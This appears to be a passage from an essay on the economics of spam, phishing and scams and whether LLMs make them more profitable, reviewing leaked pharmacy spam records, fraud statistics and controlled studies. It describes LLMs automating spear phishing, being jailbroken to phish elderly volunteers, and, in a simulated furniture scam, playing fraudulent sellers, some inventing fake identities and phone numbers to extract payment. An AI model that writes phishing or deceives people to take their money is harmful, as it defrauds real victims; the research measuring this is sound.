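A few years later, researchers got actual sales records rather than estimates. The owners of rival Russian pharmacy businesses fell out, somebody broke into their systems, and the databases leaked. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2012) analysed the records of three of these businesses, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, covering more than $185 million in sales to over a million customers. The researchers had bought drugs from all three in earlier studies and found every one of their own orders in the right database, which was evidence that the records were genuine.

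All three were affiliate programmes. Each programme ran the websites, took the payments and had the drugs shipped. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, brought in customers for a commission, usually 30–40%. SpamIt's affiliates relied mainly on email, while GlavMed's mostly manipulated search results.

The books suggest that *Spamalytics* missed some of the value of a sale. Repeat orders made up 27% of GlavMed's revenue and 38% of SpamIt's. The average order was also larger than in the Storm experiment, at $115 for GlavMed and $135 for SpamIt. In several hundred test purchases the researchers almost always received a product, although many people had assumed that such pharmacies took the money and sent nothing.

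In another respect, *Spamalytics* may have overestimated Storm's earnings. The leaked records identify Storm's operator, who also ran a second botnet called Waledac. They span almost three years and show that SpamIt paid him $169,000 for advertising its sites, or about $59,000 a year. Kanich and colleagues' estimate implied commissions of about $1.75 million a year, roughly thirty times as much. The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because he may have sent customers to other programmes or rented his machines to other spammers. But the gap is a good reason not to rely on the $3.5 million estimate.

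RX-Promotion's monthly balance sheets show what happened to the money from March to September 2010, when it sold $7.8 million of drugs.

| Where $100 of sales went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commissions to affiliates | $38 |
| Drugs and shipping | $18 |
| Payment processing | $13 |
| Other direct costs | $2 |
| Overheads, such as staff, web hosting, fines and marketing | $13 |
| Profit | $16 |

According to chat logs between the people running GlavMed and SpamIt, the two businesses made a profit of 10–20% of sales, so RX-Promotion's margin was not unusual. These margins were thin, given that GlavMed and SpamIt sold Viagra for an average of 25 times what they paid for it. They were also precarious, and RX-Promotion ran at a loss for at least one month when it temporarily lost card processing for controlled drugs.

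### How little of the cost was writing

The balance sheets don't list writing separately. Its cost is included in the affiliates' $38 and was probably tiny, because Storm had automated the writing too. Its operators wrote templates in a simple programming language, and each infected machine filled them in with subject lines and random details from a list. This made every email different, which helped the emails get past filters. If the researchers saw 1.5% of the campaign, Storm sent about 23 billion pharmacy emails in those 26 days. At that volume, a template that cost $1,000 to write would have cost about 4 cents per million emails.

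Having an LLM write each email afresh would cost more than that. Glyph's hypothetical spammer used one to raise his conversion rate from 1% to 5%. Storm's rate was more than 100,000 times lower than 1%, and its sender would have earned about $4 in commissions per million emails. A fivefold improvement would add $16 per million, so the LLM would be worth using only if it wrote each email for less than 0.0016 cents. An LLM could instead write one better template for almost nothing, but a spammer could already have hired a copywriter to do that in 2008.

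For this kind of spam, then, cheaper text alone should change very little, though better text might do more. Better wording wouldn't help with mail servers that refuse a message because of the machine it came from, but many of the emails that got past the servers ended up in junk folders. A model that could write emails that stayed out of the junk folder would raise the conversion rate. That gain would come from quality, though, and the argument about error tolerance is supposed to work for AI that is cheap and bad.

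The affiliates' earnings also suggest that a shortage of text was not what limited them. GlavMed and RX-Promotion let almost anyone join, and their median affiliates earned $292 and $428 a year. At SpamIt, which was invitation-only, the median was $3,320. Across the three programmes, the top tenth of affiliates brought in 75–90% of revenue, and the five most successful each made more than $1 million within twelve months. McCoy and colleagues could not fully explain who succeeded. The top earners had mostly joined early, and botnet owners did not dominate the list. The highest earner, at $4.6 million, advertised on the web rather than by email. A tool that helps more beginners send spam would mostly add affiliates who earn a few hundred dollars a year.

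### What everybody else paid

Spam costs other people far more than it brings in. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is a cost of about $100 for each dollar of revenue. The revenue estimate looks plausible given the leaked books, in which SpamIt alone had sales of a little over $30 million a year.

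The ratio compares American costs with global revenue, so counting the rest of the world's costs would push it higher. Comparing costs with profit instead of revenue would also raise it, because much of the $200 million went on pills, postage and card fees. In a 2012 working-paper version, Reiley and Rao describe the ratio in terms of profit and put it at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of car pollution.

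If the 100-to-1 ratio of other people's costs to spammers' revenue held for Storm, its average sale of about $98 would have cost other people nearly $10,000. That is less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 12.4 million emails sent per sale, and no single recipient loses enough to do much about it. A rise in spam can therefore cost the public a serious amount without making spammers noticeably richer. Evidence that AI has increased the volume of junk would be relevant to the claim about growth, but it would be weak evidence on whether attackers had gained an advantage. Rao and Reiley also warn that many proposed remedies overlook how readily spammers adapt.

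### More stolen passwords than anyone could use

The pharmacies could take card payments because they had something to sell. A thief with a stolen bank password had to move the money out himself, usually through money mules whose accounts soon became useless, which limited his earnings however many passwords he had.

Stolen bank passwords were plentiful. Florêncio and Herley cite a study in which a single botnet, Torpig, collected 8,310 of them in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per money mule, emptying all those accounts would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. The supply of stolen passwords kept growing afterwards. In *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?*, Li, Ranieri and colleagues (2017) found 12.4 million potential victims of ready-made phishing kits and 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from data breaches between March 2016 and March 2017, though these came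 from many kinds of online services, not only banks.

*Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) argues that stolen credentials sold so cheaply because money mules were scarce. In one study, sellers offered accounts containing $10 million for $500. In another, by the security company Symantec, sellers asked $163 million for access to $5.3 billion, or about 3%. If emptying the accounts were easy, thieves would do it themselves instead of selling the credentials at these prices.

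The prices are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from advertisements in chat rooms full of swindlers. Florêncio and Herley knew of no published study that had observed a completed sale. A low asking price could also mean that the passwords were made up.

Their argument from the banks' incentives doesn't depend on prices. If anyone with a password could send money out untraceably and irreversibly, any customer could send her own savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect the refund that American banks owe for unauthorised transfers. Banks could not survive offering refunds to everyone under those conditions, so they must be able to reverse or trace the transfers.

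A thief also couldn't easily get around this by stealing amounts too small to notice. To take $10,000 in steps of $10, he needs all 1,000 transfers to go undetected. For even a 50% chance of that, the probability of detection has to be below 0.07% for each transfer. That means a success rate above 99.9%, which is stricter than the shop's 95% in the refund example because one failure can end the whole scheme.

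In actual thefts, criminals kept only part of the money they tried to take. Florêncio and Herley list five attacks on businesses and a charity in which thieves moved about $5 million in total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it. These cases had reached the news, so that share may not be typical. FBI figures reported by Krebs on Security (2010) cover many more victims. Thieves using the password-stealing program Zeus tried to take $220 million from small and medium-sized American companies and got away with $70 million. They used more than 3,500 money mules, or about $20,000 per mule. At that rate, they would have needed about 11,000 mules to get the full $220 million.

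The limit varies. In a more recent case of bank account takeover, the Justice Department reported attempted losses of about $28 million and actual losses of $14.6 million, so the thieves kept roughly half of what they tried to steal. Florêncio and Herley's reasoning also applies only to consumer accounts in the United States, and it rests mostly on the refund rules rather than on thieves' records. But where mules are scarce, a better phishing email only adds to a supply of stolen passwords that is already larger than thieves can use. Florêncio and Herley also argued that making passwords harder to steal might not reduce the harm at all, because thieves would still have more than their mules could handle.

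### Scams that need a conversation

Hardly anyone in these businesses had to talk to victims, because a website sold the pills and a program stole the passwords. RX-Promotion's only expense for dealing with the public was customer service, which cost $124,000 over the seven months, or 1.6% of sales. If a chatbot had done all that work for free, profit would have risen from about 16% of sales to 18%.

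A romance or investment scam has very different costs, because somebody may spend weeks writing to a victim before the victim sends any money. Such operations still employ many people. According to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026), police in Dubai, working with American and Chinese authorities, closed at least nine centres that ran cryptocurrency investment frauds. An arrest count doesn't show what the staff were paid or how many conversations they held for each victim who paid. But if wages are the largest cost, an LLM that can hold the conversation cuts that cost, which was very small for the pharmacies.

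The pharmacy figures are misleading about these scams in other ways. An extra visitor to a website costs its owner practically nothing, so it mattered little to Storm's operators that 10,494 people looked around and left. Herley's model implies that a scammer who had to spend hours on each of them would have gone broke. The pharmacies also needed card companies to keep accepting their business, whereas victims of investment scams often send the money themselves, which makes it harder to recover. Estimating what an LLM saves such a scammer requires knowing how many hours of conversation go into each payment, which the pharmacy study could not measure because it followed visitors only as far as the checkout button.

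## Controlled tests of AI doing a scammer's work

Researchers can't ethically run a whole scam, because somebody would lose money. They have instead measured persuasion in separate parts of the job: getting a stranger to click a link, winning somebody's trust over a week, and talking a simulated buyer into paying.

### Getting a click

*Spear phishing* means sending each target an email written for that person. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses LLMs to automate the whole process. It searches the web for information about a person, builds a profile, writes an email to suit it and records whether the person clicks the link. They recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

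The AI's emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as an email written by human experts. AI emails that a person had checked and touched up got 56%, and a lightly adapted piece of ordinary spam got 12%. The 12% probably overstates how well ordinary spam does, because email providers blocked some of the spam texts in pilot tests and the researchers dropped or reworded them. No filter blocked any of the AI emails.

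The tie between the AI and the experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had about 25 people, so one click moved the rate by four percentage points, and the true gap could be more than 25 points in either direction. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join a research project, while the AI wrote to each person individually. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake turned the rest of the message into one long link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended (38%). That difference may be due to chance, but it leaves the experts' true click rate very uncertain.

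*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 7,741 staff of a German university, as part of its phishing training. The study's tool started with only an email address, whereas Heiding's recruits had supplied their university and field of work. It also used open models on private machines instead of the leading commercial ones. The tool wrote personal emails to 3,310 people. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote them to 100 others, with five minutes to look each person up and two to write.

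| Type of email | Click rate in Heiding and colleagues | Click rate in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by an LLM | not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, written by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personal, written by an LLM | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by an LLM and checked by people | 56% | not tested |

At the German university, the human writer's emails had 2.4 times the click rate of the AI's. With only 100 handwritten emails, the human's true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's 10%. The overall click rate is harder to interpret because the university had warned its staff a week earlier, which probably lowered it, but had also exempted the emails from its spam filter, which raised it.

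Clicks still cost less with the AI. Its emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. Seven minutes of a person's time costs 26 cents at $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use as the global average wage, or $1.08 per click. At the American average of $34.55 an hour, a click costs nearly $17. So a scammer with plenty of addresses gets more clicks for his money from the AI, even if it is less than half as persuasive as a person, but one with only a few good targets will get more out of them by writing the emails himself.

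In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, with each person receiving between one and three. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the people but 4.5% of the emails. Heiding and Lermen call these 12 people "compromised", although the link only took them to a page explaining the study.

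Emails from Meta's model got eight clicks out of 91, while the other four models together got four out of nearly 180. The models wrote different emails, so the difference may be due more to what the emails offered than to which model wrote them. The experiment shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing, but it included no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI made them more likely to click.

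### What a click is worth

A click earns a scammer nothing by itself. Heiding and colleagues therefore built an economic model in which the expected profit from one email is

*m* · *p* · *q* − *w* · *t* − *C*

where

- *p* is the click rate from the trial;
- *q* is the share of clicks that lead to money;
- *m* is the amount each successful attack brings in, which they set at $136 from an industry estimate;
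- *w* is what the scammer could earn per hour elsewhere, either $34.55 or $2.25;
- *t* is the human time spent on each email, in hours;
- *C* is 1 cent for web domains, which filters block after about 100 emails, plus 4 cents for computing if an AI writes the email.

Nobody has good data on *q* for phishing, so the paper uses rates from legitimate online marketing: 0.6% (real estate, the lowest), 2.35% (the median) and 7.9% (food and drink, the highest). The results below use the median rate and the lower wage.

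| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Cost of human time per email | $1.12 (30 minutes) | $0.04 (1 minute) |
| Other costs per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Profit per email | $0.60 | $1.63 |
| Profit per hour of human time | $1.20 | $98 |

The AI and the expert bring in almost the same money per email. Nearly all of the AI's advantage comes from saving 29 minutes of work.

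Heiding and colleagues say that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but they do not show how they arrived at this number. Its most likely source is a pair of figures in an earlier version (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. In that version, with Russian wages and the highest *q*, the AI earned $338.60 an hour and the expert $6.10, a ratio of about 55. In the 2026 version, the ratio is 82 at the median *q* and 36 at the highest. The ratio varies this much because the expert's hourly profit is close to zero, so small changes in that profit change the ratio a lot. Profit per email gives a more stable ratio, with the AI earning 2.7 times as much as the expert at the median *q* and 1.2 times as much at the highest.

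The scammer also has to build the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this takes 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour, or $16,120. Dividing this cost by the AI's profit per email gives the number of targets the scammer needs to break even.

| Share of clicks that lead to money | AI's profit per email | Targets needed to recover $16,120 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | $5.69 | 2,832 |
| 2.35% | $1.63 | 9,878 |
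| 0.6% | $0.35 | 45,860 |

The tool needs more targets to beat an expert who writes emails by hand than it needs to pay for itself. Heiding and colleagues put the crossover at around 5,000 targets, but the costs in their table imply about 16,000, because the AI saves only about a dollar per email. The exact number hardly matters in practice, because the main benefit of automation is that a lone scammer can run a campaign too large to do by hand. At half an hour each, 16,000 emails would take one expert 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. With the tool, one person could do the same job in under seven weeks.

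However, the comparison takes the experts' time and click rate from different tasks. The half hour per email comes from timing two of the researchers as they looked up four people and wrote to each individually. The 54% click rate comes from one email that the experts sent to everybody in their group. If they spent half an hour on that email and sent it to 24 people, it took 75 seconds per recipient, and the expert's profit per email would be slightly higher than the AI's. The AI therefore has a large advantage only when the targets are too varied for a single template to suit them. Heiding and colleagues reasonably expect that to be true of any large group, but their trial did not test it.

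The same model gives the break-even click rate, which bears more directly on the threshold claim. At the median *q* and the lower wage, the expert's individually written emails break even at a click rate of 36%, and the AI's at 2.7%. This supports the claim that automation lets a scammer profit from much less persuasive emails. The 10% click rate that Czybik and colleagues measured is well above the AI's threshold. At the lowest *q*, however, the AI's emails break even at 10.7%, so a campaign with a 10% click rate would lose a little money.

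All of this depends on *q*, which could be lower than any rate seen in marketing. People who click on a phishing link may become suspicious on the next page, unlike people who click on a food advertisement, who usually want food. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, such as the time a thief with a stolen bank password needs to find a money mule. They acknowledge that this omission probably makes their profit estimates too high.

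### Winning trust over a week

Getting a victim to click a link matters less in scams that take weeks of conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 had been low-level scammers, mostly trafficking victims whom criminal gangs had forced to do the work. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

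These interviews help show how much of a scam operation's labor goes into conversation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built up their trust, working from scripts. The other 13% took over once a victim was ready to invest, or managed the operation, its technology and its money laundering. Gressel and colleagues pieced this together from floor plans that trafficking victims drew and staffing data that the division's HR personnel confirmed. Other operations may divide the work differently, so the 87% may not hold across the industry.

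All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in messages for it to translate, polish or answer, then pasted the results back into the chat. Nobody described an LLM running the trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and police raids on the compounds to change this.

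A trial with 22 people, mostly from a university community, tested whether an LLM could do a scammer's work. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, one human and one LLM, for at least 15 minutes a day each over a week. Participants didn't know that one partner was an LLM. On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) did so for the LLM, and about four (18%) did so for the human. Participants also gave the LLM higher trust scores, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (*p* = 0.007).

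The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not professional scammers, and they did the chatting as part of their normal jobs. The human also recommended a puzzle app while the LLM recommended a productivity app, so some people may have preferred the productivity app. That could matter a lot with a gap of only six people. And because participants had agreed to chat every day, the trial could not show whether an LLM can hold the interest of a stranger who has not agreed to chat.

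Still, participants liked talking to the LLM. They sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages, and one described the experience as "almost addictive". Several praised it as a good listener. A worker in a scam compound may have dozens of chats open at once and would struggle to be as attentive to each person. The LLM was better at this part of the job because it could reply attentively to everyone, which has little to do with error tolerance.

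An LLM that took over the early work would not necessarily multiply the number of victims. The Myanmar division had about 260 people finding and befriending targets, and about 40 doing everything else. If those 40 were already busy, they could not keep up with ten times as many trusting victims. The gang could hire more specialists, pass on only the richest victims, or keep the number of victims the same and save the cost of housing and guarding 260 people. Trafficked workers are cheap, so the saving may be smaller than the headcount suggests, but a smaller operation is harder for the police to find.

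### Asking for the money

Squire's experiment with the free-furniture scam continues as far as payment but has no human participants, since the same model played both the seller and the buyer. Each of the ten models had 30 conversations with each of four kinds of buyer, making 1,200 in all. Three kinds were willing to pay in advance if the seller gave them payment details and, for some, a delivery time or the option of paying half. The fourth, the "guarded" buyer, disliked sending money to strangers and wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again.

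Squire found that 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%) ended with the buyer paying, usually by the third turn, and only five had no clear outcome. Among conversations in which the seller neither refused nor gave a warning, the three easier buyers paid between 87% and 92% of the time, and the guarded buyer 21%. Because the three easier buyers took so little persuading, their high figures mostly show that the models could keep up a believable sales conversation and ask for the money at the right moment.

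| Seller | Buyer paid (of 120) | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Guarded buyer paid (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 104 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| GLM | 102 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Kimi | 99 | 13 | 4 | 19 |
| Nemotron | 92 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT | 90 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen | 89 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 78 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Muse | 58 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 25 | 7 | 88 | 0 |
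| Grok | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The biggest differences come from the models' willingness to run the scam rather than their skill at it. Grok refused every time. Muse often dropped the role to warn the buyer. Claude Opus usually kept playing the seller but let the buyer pay on delivery, which defeats the scam because there is no furniture to deliver. These all count as failures for the scammer, and together they account for 384 conversations, or 32%. They are only a small setback for him, because he can switch to a model that fails less often. The same models might behave differently with real customers, and a few of the conversations contained signs that the seller suspected a test.

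The set-up also partly explains the guarded buyer's resistance. Claude Sonnet, GPT and Claude Opus agreed to payment on delivery with this buyer in nearly every conversation. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often invented the identity that the buyer had asked for. Kimi gave the guarded buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and received a payment in all 16. Schneier and Raghavan called this kind of confident invention a feature in a scam. Every phone number that the sellers invented was in the 555 range, which is set aside for fiction and familiar to Americans from films. The simulated buyers could not call the numbers. A real person who called would have found out that the number was fake, so asking for a phone number and calling it may protect people better than asking protected these buyers.

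Running both the sellers and the buyers cost at most $18.12, or 1.5 cents per conversation. At that price, one $70 payment covers about 4,700 conversations, and one $35 payment covers about 2,300. Real buyers could therefore pay thousands of times less often than the simulated ones before the conversations cost more than they brought in.

Squire left out the scammer's other costs, such as the cost of an account that the marketplace doesn't shut down. In Gressel and colleagues' interviews, scammers often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a social media profile, which gives a rough idea of what an account costs. If a $70 identity lasts for 100 conversations before the marketplace closes the account, it adds 70 cents to the cost of each conversation. To break even, the scammer then needs to receive one $70 payment in about 98 conversations instead of one in 4,700. If the account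 lasts for only ten conversations, he needs one in ten. A marketplace that closes fake accounts quickly could therefore reduce his profits far more than a rise in the price of AI would.

### Cheap errors and expensive ones

None of these experiments was designed to vary the AI's accuracy, so they cannot clearly show whether it succeeded because scams tolerate its errors or because it no longer makes many. Heiding and colleagues' trial comes closest, because in one group people checked the AI's work before it went out.

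The AI's work needed little correction. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described the wrong person. The researchers would have sent 71% of the emails unchanged, and most of the rest needed only a different word or phrase. A year earlier, they had rated only 25% of AI-written emails good enough to send unchanged, though that figure may come from very few emails, since the earlier percentages are all multiples of 25. Czybik and colleagues note that in that earlier work, AI emails reached click rates of up to 44%, while the best human ones reached 79%. The recruits and emails differed between the studies, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that better writing mattered.

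Checking raised the click rate only from 54% to 56%, a difference of less than one person in a group of 25. At the median *q* and the lower wage, it cut the scammer's profit from $98 an hour to about $40. He does better to let the occasional email go to the wrong person, because that email costs him only a few cents. In the refund example, by contrast, checking every decision turned a heavy loss into a profit.

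Gressel and colleagues saw the same tolerance in conversation. Their LLM sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and participants accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". The researchers had programmed it to make small typing mistakes and wait before replying, because text that was too perfect and too prompt would have looked artificial. But they also gave it summaries of earlier conversations and a daily plan to keep it coherent for a week. A bot that forgot everything overnight would have tested people's tolerance much more severely.

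Czybik and colleagues found one sign that errors might make AI phishing less effective. People with the most public information about them were about half as likely to click on the AI's emails as people with less. One possible reason is that the AI's profiles strayed further from the source text when there was more of it, so the AI may have left out important details or made things up. Another is that people with long public profiles receive more unsolicited email and have become better at ignoring it. People with the most public information also clicked slightly less on generic emails, but that difference could be chance.

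So the AI in these tests was fairly good, and it was doing work where a failure does the scammer little harm. Gressel and colleagues' insiders said that gangs leave the final stage, in which the victim hands over serious money, to their most skilled people, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a victim who is ready to invest is worth $50,000 and that a specialist's time costs $500. Using a free LLM instead would save the gang $500 per victim, but if the LLM succeeded even two percentage points less often, the gang would lose $1,000 per victim on average. The gang can tolerate thousands of clumsy opening messages, but for the final stage it would need an LLM almost as reliable as its best people.

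## What fraud and spam data show since chatbots spread

In experiments, LLMs have done much of a scammer's work cheaply. If criminals have used them widely since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, fraud should have grown faster than before, and a rising share of it should involve AI. American records allow a rough check of both predictions.

### Reported losses before and after ChatGPT

Two federal agencies publish yearly totals of the losses that victims report. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center at $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion, up 27%. Some victims report to both agencies, so adding the totals would count some losses twice.

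| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change | Losses reported to the FTC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | $3.4 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | $5.8 billion | +71% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | $8.8 billion | +52% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | $10.0 billion | +14% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $12.5 billion | +25% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $15.9 billion | +27% |

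In percentage terms, losses grew fastest before ChatGPT could have affected them. Between 2020 and 2022 they rose by an average of 57% a year in the FBI's figures and 61% in the FTC's. Over the next three years the averages were 27% and 22%. The annual increase in dollars hardly changed. The FBI's total rose by about $3 billion a year before ChatGPT and $3.5 billion a year after it, while the FTC's rose by $2.7 billion and then $2.4 billion.

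This is evidence against a sudden surge, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Percentage growth tends to slow as totals get larger, and the pandemic may have inflated the early figures by moving more of life online, so growth might have slowed further without AI. The effect could also have started late. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards all used ChatGPT daily, and growth did pick up in 2024 after a slow 2023. Two years of faster growth are too few to tell a new trend from ordinary variation.

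The rise also came mostly from larger losses per complaint rather than from more complaints. Complaints to the FBI rose 27%, from 791,790 in 2020 to 1,008,597 in 2025, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. According to the FTC, the number of fraud reports was stable in 2024, but a larger share of the people reporting had lost money. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* quotes an FTC official who attributes the long rise largely to people losing $100,000 or more.

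In Herley's model, by contrast, cheaper conversation lets scammers defraud more people but doesn't increase the average loss per victim. An LLM that wins trust better than a person does might raise that average, but the increase would come from the LLM's skill, not from scammers' tolerance for its errors.

Cryptocurrency investment fraud fits the model better. Complaints about it rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss fell from about $139,000 to $117,000. We would expect this if scammers now found it worthwhile to pursue less promising people. The FBI credits Operation Level Up, its programme against these schemes, with preventing more than $500 million in losses since 2024. Even if all of those losses were prevented in 2025, they would come to about $8,000 per complaint, well short of the $22,000 drop. But people with smaller losses may have become more willing to complain.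 And among people over 60, the average loss to investment fraud of all kinds rose by about 7%.

### The share that involves AI

The FBI first published a figure for AI-related complaints in its 2025 report, so its data cannot yet show whether the share is rising. The FTC's statement on 2025 gives no AI share. The other main source, Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), surveyed 5,173 adults about scams in 2025. Six per cent had personally lost money to one, which implies 15.1 million victims and losses of about $68 billion. Twelve per cent of the scams that respondents described included AI or a deepfake (a faked recording or video of a real person).

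| Measure for 2025 | AI-related | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Losses reported to the FBI | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |
| – investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| – romance and similar scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| – business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Scams described to Gallup | | | 12% |

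In *business email compromise*, a criminal poses as an executive, supplier or employee to get a company to send money to the wrong account.

The two sources differ partly because they identify AI differently. Gallup gave victims a list of features and asked whether each was part of the scam. The FBI tags a complaint when it mentions AI, and a victim who suspects AI may not think to mention it. The sources also cover different populations, since half of the scams in Gallup's survey cost $500 or less, while the average complaint to the FBI involves more than $20,000. Gallup's 12% is a share of scams, whereas the FBI's 4.3% is a share of dollars. Gallup's figure is also based on only about 500 scams, of which about 60 involved AI, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 9% to 15%.

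Both sources miss AI use that victims did not notice, as Gallup acknowledges. Someone who receives a well-written email cannot tell who or what wrote it. The FBI's tag can also overcount AI use, because a complaint about a fake investment in an "AI trading robot" mentions AI even if people ran the whole scheme. That may be one reason investment fraud has a higher AI share than other crimes.

The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and the total for investment fraud as evidence that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That may well be true, but the gap could be just as large if most of the scams had used no AI.

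The average loss in complaints with the AI tag is about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it doesn't show that AI makes scams twice as lucrative. Investment fraud, where losses are very large, makes up 19% of the AI-tagged complaints and only 7% of all complaints. Outside investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 with the tag and $13,100 overall.

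The AI-tagged complaints can explain at most 21% of the rise in losses reported to the FBI in 2025, which was about $4.3 billion. That figure assumes that none of the tagged losses would have happened without AI and that there were none the year before. If Gallup's 12% applied to all the dollars reported to the FBI, the same assumptions would give 59%. Counting the many scams that would have gone ahead without AI inflates both percentages, while leaving out AI that nobody noticed lowers them. Both errors could be large, so the true contribution might be a few per cent of the rise or more than half of it.

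### Other things that move the totals

Reported losses can rise because more victims report fraud, even if fraud hasn't grown. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses. If the FTC's figures captured 5% of the money lost in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, that change alone would account for the entire 27% increase the FTC recorded.

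Surveys suggest that reporting is more common than those agencies believe. In Gallup's data, 13% of scams reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a poll in which 15% of victims had gone to federal law enforcement. Estimates of total losses depend heavily on the assumed reporting rate. The FTC, allowing for unreported losses, estimated that fraud cost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, almost three times Gallup's figure for 2025.

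People are also more likely to report large losses. Gallup found that 3% of scams costing less than $125 reached the FTC or federal authorities, compared with 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. If scammers used chatbots to take small sums from many more people, the official figures would miss most of the increase. The data sources can change too. The FTC draws on nearly 180, including companies and other agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

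Phishing complaints to the FBI from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Phishing against this age group could have increased seventeenfold in two years, but a change in how people fill in the form or how the FBI classifies complaints seems likelier. These figures alone therefore don't show that AI caused an explosion of phishing.

Payment methods also matter, because cryptocurrency lets scammers collect money in a way that banks can't easily reverse. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, or 54% of losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Like the AI tag, the cryptocurrency tag depends on a mention in the complaint, but victims usually know how they paid. Cryptocurrency can't fully explain the recent rise, though, because losses in complaints that mention it grew by 22% in 2025, while the remaining losses grew by about 30%.

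Losses to *imposter scams*, in which somebody pretends to be a bank, an official or a relative, rose by nearly 20% in 2025 to $3.5 billion, according to the FTC, while losses to all fraud rose by 27%. If AI were the main driver of the increase, one might expect imposter scams to grow fastest, because fluent messages and cloned voices should help there. Reports of government impersonation rose by 40%, but the FTC attributes this partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls. Those messages need a link and a plausible threat, and scammers can send the same one to millions of phones.

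Investment scams account for about two thirds of the increase in total reported losses. People reported losing $7.9 billion to these scams to the FTC in 2025. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier FTC figure of $5.7 billion, from the year when total losses were $12.5 billion, so investment scam losses rose by $2.2 billion. An LLM could save a lot of labour in these scams, but cryptocurrency and forced labour had made large operations possible before chatbots, and the totals don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

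### AI-written text in malicious email

Researchers can study the messages themselves instead of relying on victims, but nobody knows for certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by testing detection on emails sent before ChatGPT's launch. Spammers were almost certainly not using LLMs then, so each one a detector labels as AI-written is a false positive. Counting these false positives shows how far to trust the detector on newer emails.

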